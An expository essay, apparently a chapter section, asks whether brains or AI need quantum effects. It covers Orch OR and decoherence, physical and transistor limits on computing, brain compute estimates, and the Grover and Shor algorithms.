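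### The microtubule theory

If thinking were uncomputable, the brain would have to use uncomputable physics. Ordinary quantum mechanics is computable, so Penrose proposed new physics. He suggested that when an object is in a superposition of two positions, the surrounding spacetime is in a superposition of two slightly different shapes. This superposition is unstable and collapses by itself into one of the two shapes. He thinks the result of such a collapse may not be computable. If he is right, replacing digital chips with qubits would not add the uncomputable process, because qubits follow ordinary quantum mechanics.

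Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the process occurs in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. Microtubules are about 25 nanometres wide, and their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. The theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), treats each tubulin as a qubit that can be in a superposition of two shapes. It holds that when enough tubulins are in superposition together, gravity collapses their joint state, and that each collapse produces a moment of experience and influences how neurons fire.

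*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reviews the calculations in Hameroff and Penrose's theory. A superposition collapses after a time t = ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational energy associated with separating the superposed mass from itself, so a larger mass collapses sooner. Hameroff and Penrose originally set t at 25 milliseconds to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second that many researchers associate with consciousness. Collapse in that time requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, as many as a few thousand neurons contain.

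### How long a superposition could last in the brain

Orch OR requires the superposition to last until gravity collapses it. Decoherence, the loss of interference through contact with the surroundings, should happen quickly in the brain, which is warm, wet and crowded with moving particles.

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) estimated how quickly quantum superpositions in the brain would be destroyed. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each of those ions would be in a superposition of being inside and outside the membrane. A single collision between one of them and a water molecule or another ion is enough to destroy the superposition, because the particle that bounces off carries information about which side the ion was on.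 With a million ions exposed to collisions, the superposition lasts about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark considered a superposition of a travelling kink of electric charge, equal to about a thousand electron charges, in two places at once. The nearest ion alone would destroy that superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, accept the result for whole neurons but object that Orch OR does not involve travelling kinks. In their version, a tubulin's two superposed states are separated by only about the width of an atomic nucleus, roughly ten million times less than the 24 nanometres Tegmark assumed. They also replace the kink's net charge with tubulin's uneven distribution of charge, and account for how the surrounding medium weakens electric forces. These changes lengthen the estimated duration of the superposition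 to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. The estimate rises to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds if a gel of the protein actin periodically encases the microtubules and keeps the water around them orderly.

| Superposition or process | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|
| Neuron both firing and not firing (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Charge kink in two places on a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Tubulin in two states (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
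| Tubulin in two states, shielded by gel (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| A neuron firing | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| Speech, thought and movement | 10⁻² to 1 |

Most of the difference between the two microtubule estimates comes from the tiny separation Hagan and colleagues use, which is about the width of an atomic nucleus. A protein that changes shape moves much further. Hagan and colleagues put this movement at about a tenth of the radius of half a tubulin unit, which is tens of thousands of nuclear widths. The lifetime in their formula is inversely proportional to the separation, so using this movement instead would reduce their unshielded estimate to around a billionth of a second. The estimates also depend heavily on the model. *Quantum Models of Mind* lists lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ seconds for a microtubule interacting with ions and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for one interacting with electric dipoles.

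Hagan and colleagues also point out that under Tegmark's formula, superpositions become shorter-lived as the temperature falls, whereas in laboratories they last longer. This suggests that the formula fails near absolute zero, but it does not show that superpositions survive at 37 °C.

Tegmark also argues more generally that if different patterns of firing correspond to different experiences, any long-lived quantum system in the brain will decohere as soon as it influences the neurons. Orch OR's defenders answer that microtubules could compute while the gel isolates them and communicate after it liquefies. This is at least logically consistent, since quantum computers also work in isolation and end with a measurement. But the theory lacks evidence that the gel provides anything like the necessary isolation.

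### Later evidence, and the question of speed

Experiments have since found some quantum behaviour in microtubules. When tryptophan, one of the amino acids in tubulin, absorbs ultraviolet light, the energy travels about 6.6 nanometres along an isolated microtubule. Ma and Wang report that simple hopping from molecule to molecule does not easily explain this distance, and that the quantum state lasts about 10⁻⁸ seconds. The anaesthetics isoflurane and etomidate shorten the distance. Rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules were also harder to anaesthetise with isoflurane. However, the light experiments were done outside the living brain, and 10⁻⁸ seconds is at least ten thousand times shorter than the firing of a neuron. The rat experiment suggests that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, but that role could be entirely classical.

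In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose changed the theory so that collapses could happen every 10⁻⁷ seconds. The superposition then doesn't need to last as long, but it must include about 10¹⁵ tubulins, roughly 50,000 times as many as before. In Tegmark's formulas, a superposition's lifetime falls in proportion to the number of charges in it. The larger superposition would therefore also break down much sooner, so the change does little to help the theory.

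Atomic nuclei are better shielded from their surroundings than electrons or whole proteins. The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed that clusters of calcium and phosphate, called Posner molecules, protect the spins of phosphorus nuclei for seconds or even minutes. Spin is a quantum property that makes a nucleus behave like a tiny magnet. Nobody has observed entanglement between nuclear spins in identified Posner molecules. In a related test, experimenters injected anaesthetised mice with either calcium-43, whose nucleus has spin, or calcium-40, whose nucleus has none, and found no significant difference in anaesthesia. Another group found signals in brain scans that follow the heartbeat and interpreted them as evidence of entanglement. Critics attribute the signals to ordinary pulsation and blood flow, and Ma and Wang found no independent replication.

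Some researchers now accept that quantum states in the brain decay quickly. In an April 2026 preprint, the physicist Onur Pusuluk argues that these states, as they decay, leave behind classical correlations that affect how soon a neuron can fire again (described in Sutter, *New Quantum Brain Theory Suggests Neurons May Hide Invisible Information*). Even if he is right, a digital simulation could include those correlations.

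None of this shows that the brain computes faster by quantum means. Quantum effects help some plants and bacteria to capture light and may help birds to sense magnetic fields, but neither case involves solving a problem in fewer steps than a classical computer would need. Human abilities don't suggest quantum computing in the brain either, since people are very poor at factoring large numbers, where the known quantum advantage is greatest. Grabowska and Gunia see no evidence that intelligence depends on quantum effects. If the brain did have a quantum shortcut, it would mainly be a problem for whole-brain emulation, the plan to copy a particular brain in software, because other kinds of AI don't have to work the way the brain does.

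### Consciousness and the formation of superpositions

AI's mathematical results are not evidence for or against the models being conscious, because a proof is equally valid whether or not the system that found it experienced anything. Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) also separate intelligence from consciousness in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, writing that Turing machines "have become intelligent but may never become conscious".

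They conjecture that a conscious moment occurs whenever a superposition forms, whereas Penrose thinks it occurs when one collapses. They start from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, and propose that consciousness is how a system experiences one definite branch. They depart from Penrose partly because of a problem with entangled qubits that are far apart. If measuring one qubit collapsed the joint state and gave all of them an experience, someone could send a message faster than light by choosing when to measure. If only the qubit measured first had the experience, the account would conflict with relativity, under which observers in relative motion can disagree about which measurement came first.

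The paper illustrates the conjecture with three qubits that all start at 0. If they change to 111, no superposition forms and nothing has an experience. If they enter an entangled superposition of 100, 010 and 001, the system experiences one of those three states. If each qubit enters a separate superposition, there are three unconnected experiences. Neven and colleagues suggest that entanglement could therefore explain why a person's sights, sounds and thoughts form a single experience.

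They also argue that superpositions may give organisms free choice. Pleasant feelings tend to accompany behaviour that keeps an organism healthy. If behaviour were determined in advance, they reason, feelings would not affect it, and evolution could not have linked pleasant feelings to healthy behaviour. But determined events can still be causes. If hunger is a process in the brain, it can make an animal eat even if everything in the brain is determined.

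The most direct test would entangle a person's brain with a quantum computer and ask whether the person's experience had become richer. No existing technology can do this. A more practical starting point is xenon, a chemically inert gas that works as an anaesthetic. Its isotopes have almost identical chemistry, but only two of the stable ones have nuclear spin. Li, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, compared those two with two isotopes without spin in four groups of mice, 80 in total, which also received a low dose of isoflurane. The xenon concentration at which half the mice could no longer turn themselves upright was 22 per cent for the isotopes with spin and 15 per cent for those without.

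Neven and colleagues want to repeat the comparison with brain organoids, which are clumps of human neural tissue two or three millimetres across, grown from stem cells. New Scientist (2024) reported that isoflurane had already reduced the electrical activity of organoids implanted in mice. The group also plans to measure the pressure at which each xenon isotope immobilises fruit flies, since xenon doesn't fully anaesthetise them at normal pressure. *Validation of Hyperbaric Pressure System with Xenon Anesthesia for Drosophila melanogaster* (2026) describes a cheap way to give flies xenon under pressure.

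In early 2026, Spiropulu and Neven wrote that xenon isotopes differed in potency in initial data that were "still unpublished". No isotope results from organoids or flies appear to have been published since. In May, Wang and Ozturk (2026) relied on the 2018 mouse experiment alone in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, and cautioned that their interpretation depends on whether that experiment can be reproduced.

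Replication would not establish the conjecture, because spin could affect anaesthesia without affecting consciousness directly. Wang and Ozturk propose that the isotopes pass at different rates through biological material whose molecules all have the same handedness. A mouse would then need more of one isotope because less of it reaches the receptors. This would not require long-lived or widespread entanglement. Christof Koch, one of Neven's co-authors, is sceptical of quantum theories of consciousness. The Allen Institute's *quantum mechanics and the puzzle of human consciousness* quotes his objection that the brain is "wet and warm".

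Neven and colleagues' conjecture also rules out consciousness in digital computers less clearly than they suggest. Electrons in an ordinary chip constantly enter superpositions, so on this view a chip contains many tiny experiences. A digital computer lacks an entangled state that spans its whole computation and could unify these experiences, but nobody has shown that the brain has one either.

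## How much room conventional hardware has left

If the brain reaches human intelligence without quantum computing, as the evidence suggests, digital computers lack nothing essential for it, but they could still be too slow or too expensive. Grabowska and Gunia say this worry drives some of the interest in quantum computers, because engineers are finding it harder to fit more transistors onto a chip and quantum machines look like a possible successor.

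How serious a limit on conventional hardware is depends on its source. The laws of physics set limits that no engineer can overcome. Transistors have tighter limits, which a different kind of chip might avoid. The limits set by money, electricity and factory capacity are tighter still, but they change from year to year.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer found a link between losing information and producing heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held. The reset reduces the cell's two possible states to one. The laws of motion never merge two states of a complete system, so the difference between them has to end up somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules.

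Physicists measure the number of possible states, W, by the entropy S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The reset lowers the cell's entropy from k ln 2 to k ln 1, which is zero. The entropy of the surroundings must therefore rise by at least k ln 2, and at temperature T this means releasing heat of at least

Q = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

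Some critics object that a computer following a fixed program holds definite data rather than random data, so two states never really merge. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, replies that any mechanism able to reset a bit from either value must let the bit move freely in twice the space, then squeeze it back. The expansion could have done work but doesn't, as when a gas leaks into an empty chamber, and the squeezing takes energy even if the bit's value was known all along.

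Present machines use far more energy than the minimum. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) describes a state-of-the-art rack of AI chips that performs about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per second on 8- to 16-bit numbers and draws 120 kilowatts. That is 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 80 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

However, an arithmetic operation erases many bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that even a very efficient chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each operation on 4-bit numbers. They assume that this count grows with the square of the number's length, which gives 480 to 48,000 switches at 16 bits. If each switch erases one bit, Landauer's minimum for a 16-bit operation is between 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. The rack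 uses roughly 2,000 to 200,000 times that minimum.

Some published estimates of the gap are much larger. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy use of logic gates at 10³ to 10⁶ times Landauer's minimum, but that of AI hardware as a whole at 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times. The second figure is based on the energy a language model uses to produce one token (a word or part of a word), and it implies a minimum of only a couple of dozen bit erasures per token. Producing a token takes about 10¹² arithmetic operations, so better chips alone could not close that gap.

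### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from the inputs 00, 01 or 10. The Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It has three inputs and three outputs, passes the first two bits through unchanged, and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original bits.

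A long program built from such gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would still produce heat. Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this in 1973. The computer copies its final answer into blank memory and then runs the computation backwards. This returns all the other cells to their starting values without erasing anything, leaving only the input and the answer. According to Bennett, this need not take much more time or memory than the original program.

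In designs that tolerate thermal noise, the heat per step approaches zero only as the machine slows towards a standstill. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) similarly argues that a computer could reach Landauer's minimum for erasure only by working infinitely slowly, and that faster operation uses more energy. Correcting errors also takes energy, because the machine must eventually erase its record of them.

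Living cells come closer to reversible computing than manufactured computers do, since the chemical steps that copy DNA into RNA are reversible in practice. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) reports that ideas from reversible computing already save some energy in electronics, but a fully reversible processor would need a substantial redesign. Quantum gates are also reversible, but classical computers could in principle share any advantage this gives.

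### Speed limits that also bind quantum computers

Energy limits how fast a computer can run. Margolus and Levitin prove in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy takes at least h/4E, where h is Planck's constant, to reach a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from its starting state.

The proof treats the system's state as a superposition of states with definite energies. The amplitude of each one rotates at a rate proportional to its energy, so after a time t the overlap between the new state and the original is

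S(t) = Σ |cₙ|² e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

Here |cₙ|² is the probability of finding energy Eₙ, and ħ is h/2π. The two states are perfectly distinguishable when S(t) is zero, which means its real and imaginary parts are both zero. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to each term gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t ≥ h/4E. A system can switch back and forth between two states in this minimum time, but a long series of different states takes twice as long per step, so each joule allows about 3 × 10³³ steps per second.

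Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied the faster rate to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. A kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (from E = mc²), which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To reach that rate, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a plasma at about a billion degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the Sun's power output. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more relevant. With one bit stored on each of 10²⁵ atomic nuclei and 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, a kilogram could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

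These figures also apply to quantum computers, since the proof covers quantum systems in general. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) explains that quantum computers can reach the limit but not exceed it. They solve certain problems faster because they need fewer operations, but no operation can be faster than the limit allows.

Lloyd's calculation assumes that every operation must take the system to a new distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that this is false by designing a quantum system that can run a program of any length in about the time its energy allows for flipping a single bit. Some of its qubits form a clock that tracks the current step, and the clock's state is a wave spread over a large share of the program. As the wave moves along, the system passes through only about three distinguishable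 states, however many gates it applies. But the clock needs a qubit for every step, so the machine grows with the program. Jordan concludes that energy alone sets no maximum speed, and that a real limit also depends on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. If anything, his result leaves more room for future computers than Lloyd's figures do.

### Distance and the cost of moving data

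Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second. Light travels 16 centimetres in one cycle. A signal crossing a 300-metre data centre takes at least a microsecond, or about 1,800 cycles, so programmers have to divide the work into parts that can run without constant communication.

The speed of light restricts how engineers build large machines, but it does not keep those machines below human performance. The brain's fastest signals travel 12 centimetres in a millisecond, while light travels 300 kilometres. A signal could therefore cross a computer the size of a city in less time than one takes to cross a brain.

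Moving data is a more immediate problem because it uses so much energy. In the figures Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from external memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as the arithmetic. AI chips save energy by using each number many times after fetching it.

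Van Berkel cites a performance model in which communication takes 20 to 50 per cent of the time needed to train a language model the size of GPT-3, depending on the generation of chip. A faster arithmetic unit would not shorten that part.

### How much computing the brain does

The human brain gives a rough idea of how much computing power general intelligence needs. The most detailed study is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations per second.

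Carlsmith's main method starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each receives a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for the effects of each signal, including learning, gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent.

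Carlsmith also considered a method based on Landauer's bound. The brain runs on about 20 watts, a figure *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) also uses. At body temperature, that is enough power to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. He finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive.

Later estimates have mostly stayed within Carlsmith's range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his figure of 10¹⁵, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) arrives at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ because it assumes that all 86 billion neurons fire at the highest rate their recovery time permits, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Carlsmith's figures for synapses imply that a typical neuron fires at most about once a second.

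The table compares these estimates with existing hardware. The largest entry is a one-gigawatt data centre with 8,000 racks. Van Berkel gives its speed as about 10²² FLOP/s, though multiplying out the figures for a single rack gives 4 × 10²¹.

| Brain estimate or machine | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Brain, plausible range (Carlsmith) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| One H100 chip | 10¹⁵ |
| Brain, with every neuron at its maximum rate | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
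| One state-of-the-art rack in 2026 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Brain, level that Carlsmith thinks is very likely enough | 10²¹ |
| One-gigawatt data centre | 4 × 10²¹ to 10²² |

A single chip from 2022 matches Carlsmith's central estimate, and the data centre exceeds it by a factor of at least four million. The estimates could still be wrong by a large factor. If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond, rather than only when a signal arrives, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to match the brain. Counting parts can also give far too high a figure. Carlsmith counted one operation per transistor per clock cycle for Nvidia's V100 chip and got a figure 200,000 times the chip's real speed.

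To be intelligent, a machine needs the right program as well as enough operations per second. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. At Carlsmith's high figure of a million operations per neuron per second, any modern phone could simulate them. Yet according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, can reproduce the worm's basic movements but not its ability to follow chemical trails or learn. The map shows which neurons connect, but researchers still lack much of the data on how each neuron behaves.

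Larger simulations have the same problem. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on a cluster with a theoretical speed of 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But nobody has mapped a human brain synapse by synapse, so the simulation could not include what a particular brain had learned.

AI developers don't need a map of the brain because they train their systems, but training takes far more computing than running them. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image classifier that needs 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture took 10¹⁹ to train. The amount of memory and how quickly it can be accessed also matter. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer reached 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, but nobody then had software that could make it as capable as a person.

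### What ordinary chips can still gain

Transistors cannot work at Landauer's minimum, because random thermal motion would keep flipping their bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors, and the amount rises with the length of the wire and the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but the energy needed per centimetre at a given voltage has barely changed since 2007.

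Ho and colleagues combine plausible values for all these quantities and estimate a limit of about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. This is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction. The energy efficiency of graphics chips, the type used for AI, has doubled roughly every 2.7 years. At that pace, they would reach the limit in the mid-2040s. The 2026 rack is already about three times as efficient as the H100, which would leave a factor of 70, though some of that improvement comes from using shorter numbers.

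If Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain is right, a chip at the limit would be about six times as efficient as the brain, performing about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the same 20 watts. The 2026 rack performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per 20 watts, about a twelfth of his estimate for the brain.

The limit applies only to digital chips that represent data as electric charge, lose energy at every switch and keep memory separate from processing. Several alternatives drop one or more of these features:

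- **Analog chips** compute with continuous voltages or currents. To add two numbers, an engineer can simply join two wires, and the currents add up. Noise limits the precision.
- **Optical connections** carry data as light, which avoids the cost of charging long wires.
- **Brain-inspired (neuromorphic) chips** can place memory beside the processing elements, as the brain does, so less data has to travel.
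- **Thermodynamic computers** make use of the random motion that other chips have to suppress. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* describes them as a leading candidate for speeding up AI, but one of its authors works for Normal Computing, a company that develops them.

An analog chip does not quite fit the definition of a classical computer, because its memory is not made of bits. But none of these designs stores and processes entangled qubits, so they would make AI cheaper but would not provide a quantum speed-up.

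### Money, electricity and chips

The limits that affect AI companies today are mostly practical. Van Berkel estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build, including $12 billion to $20 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion to $18 billion for electrical equipment. Energy costs only about $600 million a year, so the main difficulty is building the site and supplying it with power and chips.

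Chip prices also suggest that supply has been tight. In August 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Ho and colleagues note that such power costs were becoming comparable to the cost of manufacturing the hardware. Much of the price was therefore the maker's markup, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if chips were plentiful.

According to van Berkel, the power used to train the largest models is growing 2.2-fold each year, while annual investment in data centres for training should grow only 1.22-fold. He infers that companies will train fewer but larger models. They can do this only until one model needs all the training capacity. That would take about four years if the largest model used a tenth of total capacity today and capacity also grew 1.22-fold a year.

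Some companies hope to avoid these constraints by putting data centres in orbit. In February 2026 SpaceX applied for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Van Berkel thinks running trained models in orbit may be feasible, but training the largest ones there is unlikely to be competitive, because links between satellites carry much less data than the cables in a data centre. Others hope quantum computers will cut AI's energy use, but that depends on whether they can speed up machine learning at all.

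### Whether any of these limits lies below superintelligence

The limits of physics almost certainly do not prevent conventional computers from reaching superintelligence. The brain works within those limits, and it weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 20 watts. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Even if each FLOP required 10,000 of these simpler operations, that would be 10²¹ times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Classical computing power is limited, as Grabowska and Gunia say, but the limit is too high to support their argument.

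Transistor technology probably does not rule out superintelligence either. At the limit Ho and colleagues calculate, a one-gigawatt data centre would perform 3 × 10²³ FLOP/s, enough for 300 million brains by the same estimate. With software as efficient as the brain's, the data centre could run a very large number of human-level systems at once, or a smaller number that each think much faster than a person does.

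The main uncertainty is how much computing power it takes to go far beyond human ability, which can't be estimated from the brain. Suppose each substantial improvement in an AI system required ten times as much computing. The remaining factor of 70 in chip efficiency would then allow fewer than two improvements, and the rest would have to come from larger data centres or better algorithms. In that case, shortages of money, power or chips could delay superintelligence by years. But more construction would ease such shortages, and a better algorithm could reduce the need for hardware.

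Better classical hardware helps much less with problems whose difficulty grows exponentially, such as trying every possible encryption key. Even one of Lloyd's ordinary-matter computers, running at 10⁴⁰ operations per second, could only search keys 50 to 60 bits longer than today's one-gigawatt sites could in the same time.

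## Which problems a quantum computer solves faster, and by how much

A quantum computer would speed up an exponential search by reducing the number of attempts, whereas faster chips shorten each attempt. It would find a 100-bit key in about 2⁵⁰ steps rather than 2¹⁰⁰. This quadratic speed-up applies to almost any problem in which a program can recognise the right answer. Exponential speed-ups are much rarer, and the best-known one, for factoring, depends on a repeating pattern in the numbers.

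### Grover's search as a rotation

Lov Grover published the general search algorithm in 1996. It needs a checking program that returns 1 for the right candidate and 0 for every other. The computer starts with an equal superposition of all N candidates, each with amplitude 1/√N, and then repeats two operations:

1. It runs the checking program once on the whole superposition, in a way that reverses the sign of the right candidate's amplitude. This is one query.
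2. It replaces every amplitude with twice the average amplitude minus the old value. This requires no knowledge of the answer.

With four candidates, one round is enough. Each amplitude starts at ½, and the query changes the right one to −½. The average is now ¼, so the second operation turns each wrong amplitude into 2 × ¼ − ½ = 0 and the right one into 2 × ¼ + ½ = 1. A measurement then gives the right answer with certainty. A classical computer might need three queries.

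Larger searches take more rounds, and a drawing shows how many. The wrong candidates always share the same amplitude, so two numbers describe the whole state, and we can draw it as an arrow of length 1 on a sheet of paper. A horizontal arrow means that a measurement would certainly give a wrong candidate, and a vertical one that it would give the right one. The arrow starts just above the horizontal, at an angle θ with sin θ = 1/√N. The query reflects it in the horizontal axis, to θ below. The second operation reflects it in the line where it started, to 3θ above. Each round therefore rotates the arrow by 2θ, and after k rounds the probability of finding the right candidate is

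sin²((2k + 1)θ)

For a trillion candidates, θ is a millionth of a radian. The arrow turns two millionths of a radian per round, so it needs about 785,000 rounds to turn through a right angle (π/2 radians). A classical computer needs 500 billion queries on average. The first round raises the probability of success from one in a trillion to nine in a trillion, and the probability reaches one-half after about 393,000 rounds. Rounds beyond 785,000 lower it again, and after about 1.57 million the arrow is almost horizontal and a measurement would almost certainly fail.

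### Why no quantum search does better

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that if a quantum algorithm can learn about the candidates only by running the checking program, it can be at most a constant factor faster than Grover's.

Suppose first that no candidate is right, so the checking program always returns 0. The squared amplitudes of the N candidates add up to 1 in each query and to T over T queries, so at least one candidate, x, has a total of at most T/N. If the algorithm is run again with x as the right answer, each query can change the final state by at most twice the size of x's amplitude in that query of the first run. The sum of these changes is largest if x has the same amplitude, 1/√N, in every query, so T queries can change the final state by at most 2T/√N.

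For a trillion candidates and a thousand queries, the limit is 0.002, so the probability of any measurement outcome differs by at most 0.002 between a search that has an answer and one that doesn't. For that difference to be large, the number of queries T must be comparable to √N, where N is the number of candidates.

This theorem is a major reason researchers do not expect quantum computers to solve NP-complete problems efficiently. These are the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Grover's algorithm needs about 2^(n/2) queries to search the 2ⁿ possible settings, which is still exponential.

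The theorem does not cover algorithms that examine the conditions instead of just testing choices, as some classical algorithms already do. Uwe Schöning's 1999 method starts with random values, then repeatedly picks a condition that fails and changes one of its variables, starting afresh if this takes too long. It needs about (4/3)ⁿ attempts for n variables. For 100 variables that is 3 × 10¹², far fewer than the 9 × 10¹⁴ queries of a plain Grover search. A quantum computer can speed up Schöning's method to about 2 million attempts, but the gain is again only a square root. Nobody has found a structure in NP-complete problems that would allow a much larger quantum speedup, or proved that none exists.

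### Planning and games

An AI that planned by exhaustive search would gain in the same way. With ten options at each of twelve steps, there are a trillion possible plans, and a classical computer needs a trillion queries to try them all. With about the same number of queries, a quantum computer could search all plans of 24 steps. In general, b options at each of d steps give bᵈ plans, and Grover's algorithm needs about b^(d/2) queries to search them. A quantum computer can therefore plan at most about twice as many steps ahead with the same number of queries.

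Quantum computers help good planners less than planners that try every plan, because good planners drop a partial plan as soon as they see it cannot work. Ashley Montanaro showed in 2015 that quantum computers can speed up this kind of search too. If a conventional search examines T partial plans, the quantum version takes roughly √T steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on the depth of the search. But if good judgement has already cut a trillion plans to ten thousand, the quantum speedup is at most a factor of a hundred, compared with a million for searching all trillion.

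Games are different because a winning strategy has to work against every reply. In 2007 Edward Farhi, Jeffrey Goldstone and Sam Gutmann found a quantum algorithm for evaluating game trees. If each position allows two moves and there are N possible final positions, this algorithm and its successors need about √N queries. A classical program that examines moves in random order needs about N^0.753, because it can reject a move as soon as it finds one good reply. With the same number of queries, a quantum computer could therefore look about one and a half times as far ahead. It could look twice as far ahead if the classical program had to check every final position.

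A classical program that usually tries the best move first needs only about √N queries, about as many as a quantum algorithm that ignores the order of moves. Judgement has already replaced much of the search in chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

### Factoring by finding a period

Peter Shor's 1994 factoring algorithm provides a far larger speed-up. It threatens RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, in which the public key contains the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key.

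Shor's algorithm converts factoring into a search for a period. To factor 21, the algorithm starts with a smaller number that shares no factor with it, such as 2. Dividing successive powers of 2 by 21 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, which then repeat. The period is 6, so 2⁶ − 1 is a multiple of 21, and it equals (2³ − 1)(2³ + 1), or 7 × 9. Neither 7 nor 9 is a multiple of 21, so each must share a factor with it. Euclid's method for finding common factors then gives 7 and 3.

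For a number hundreds of digits long, the period can be astronomically large, and only this part of the work needs a quantum computer. For 21, it proceeds as follows:

1. The computer prepares an equal superposition of the exponents x from 0 to 511.
2. It calculates the remainder of 2ˣ for all of them at once, in a second group of qubits.
3. It measures the second group. If the result is 4, only the exponents with that remainder survive, namely 2, 8, 14 and so on. Measuring an exponent now would be useless, because the starting point of the series varies from run to run.
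4. It applies a quantum Fourier transform, which gives each possible result y an amplitude made up of one contribution from each surviving exponent. Drawn as arrows, these contributions turn by 6y/512 of a full circle from one exponent to the next.
5. It measures y.

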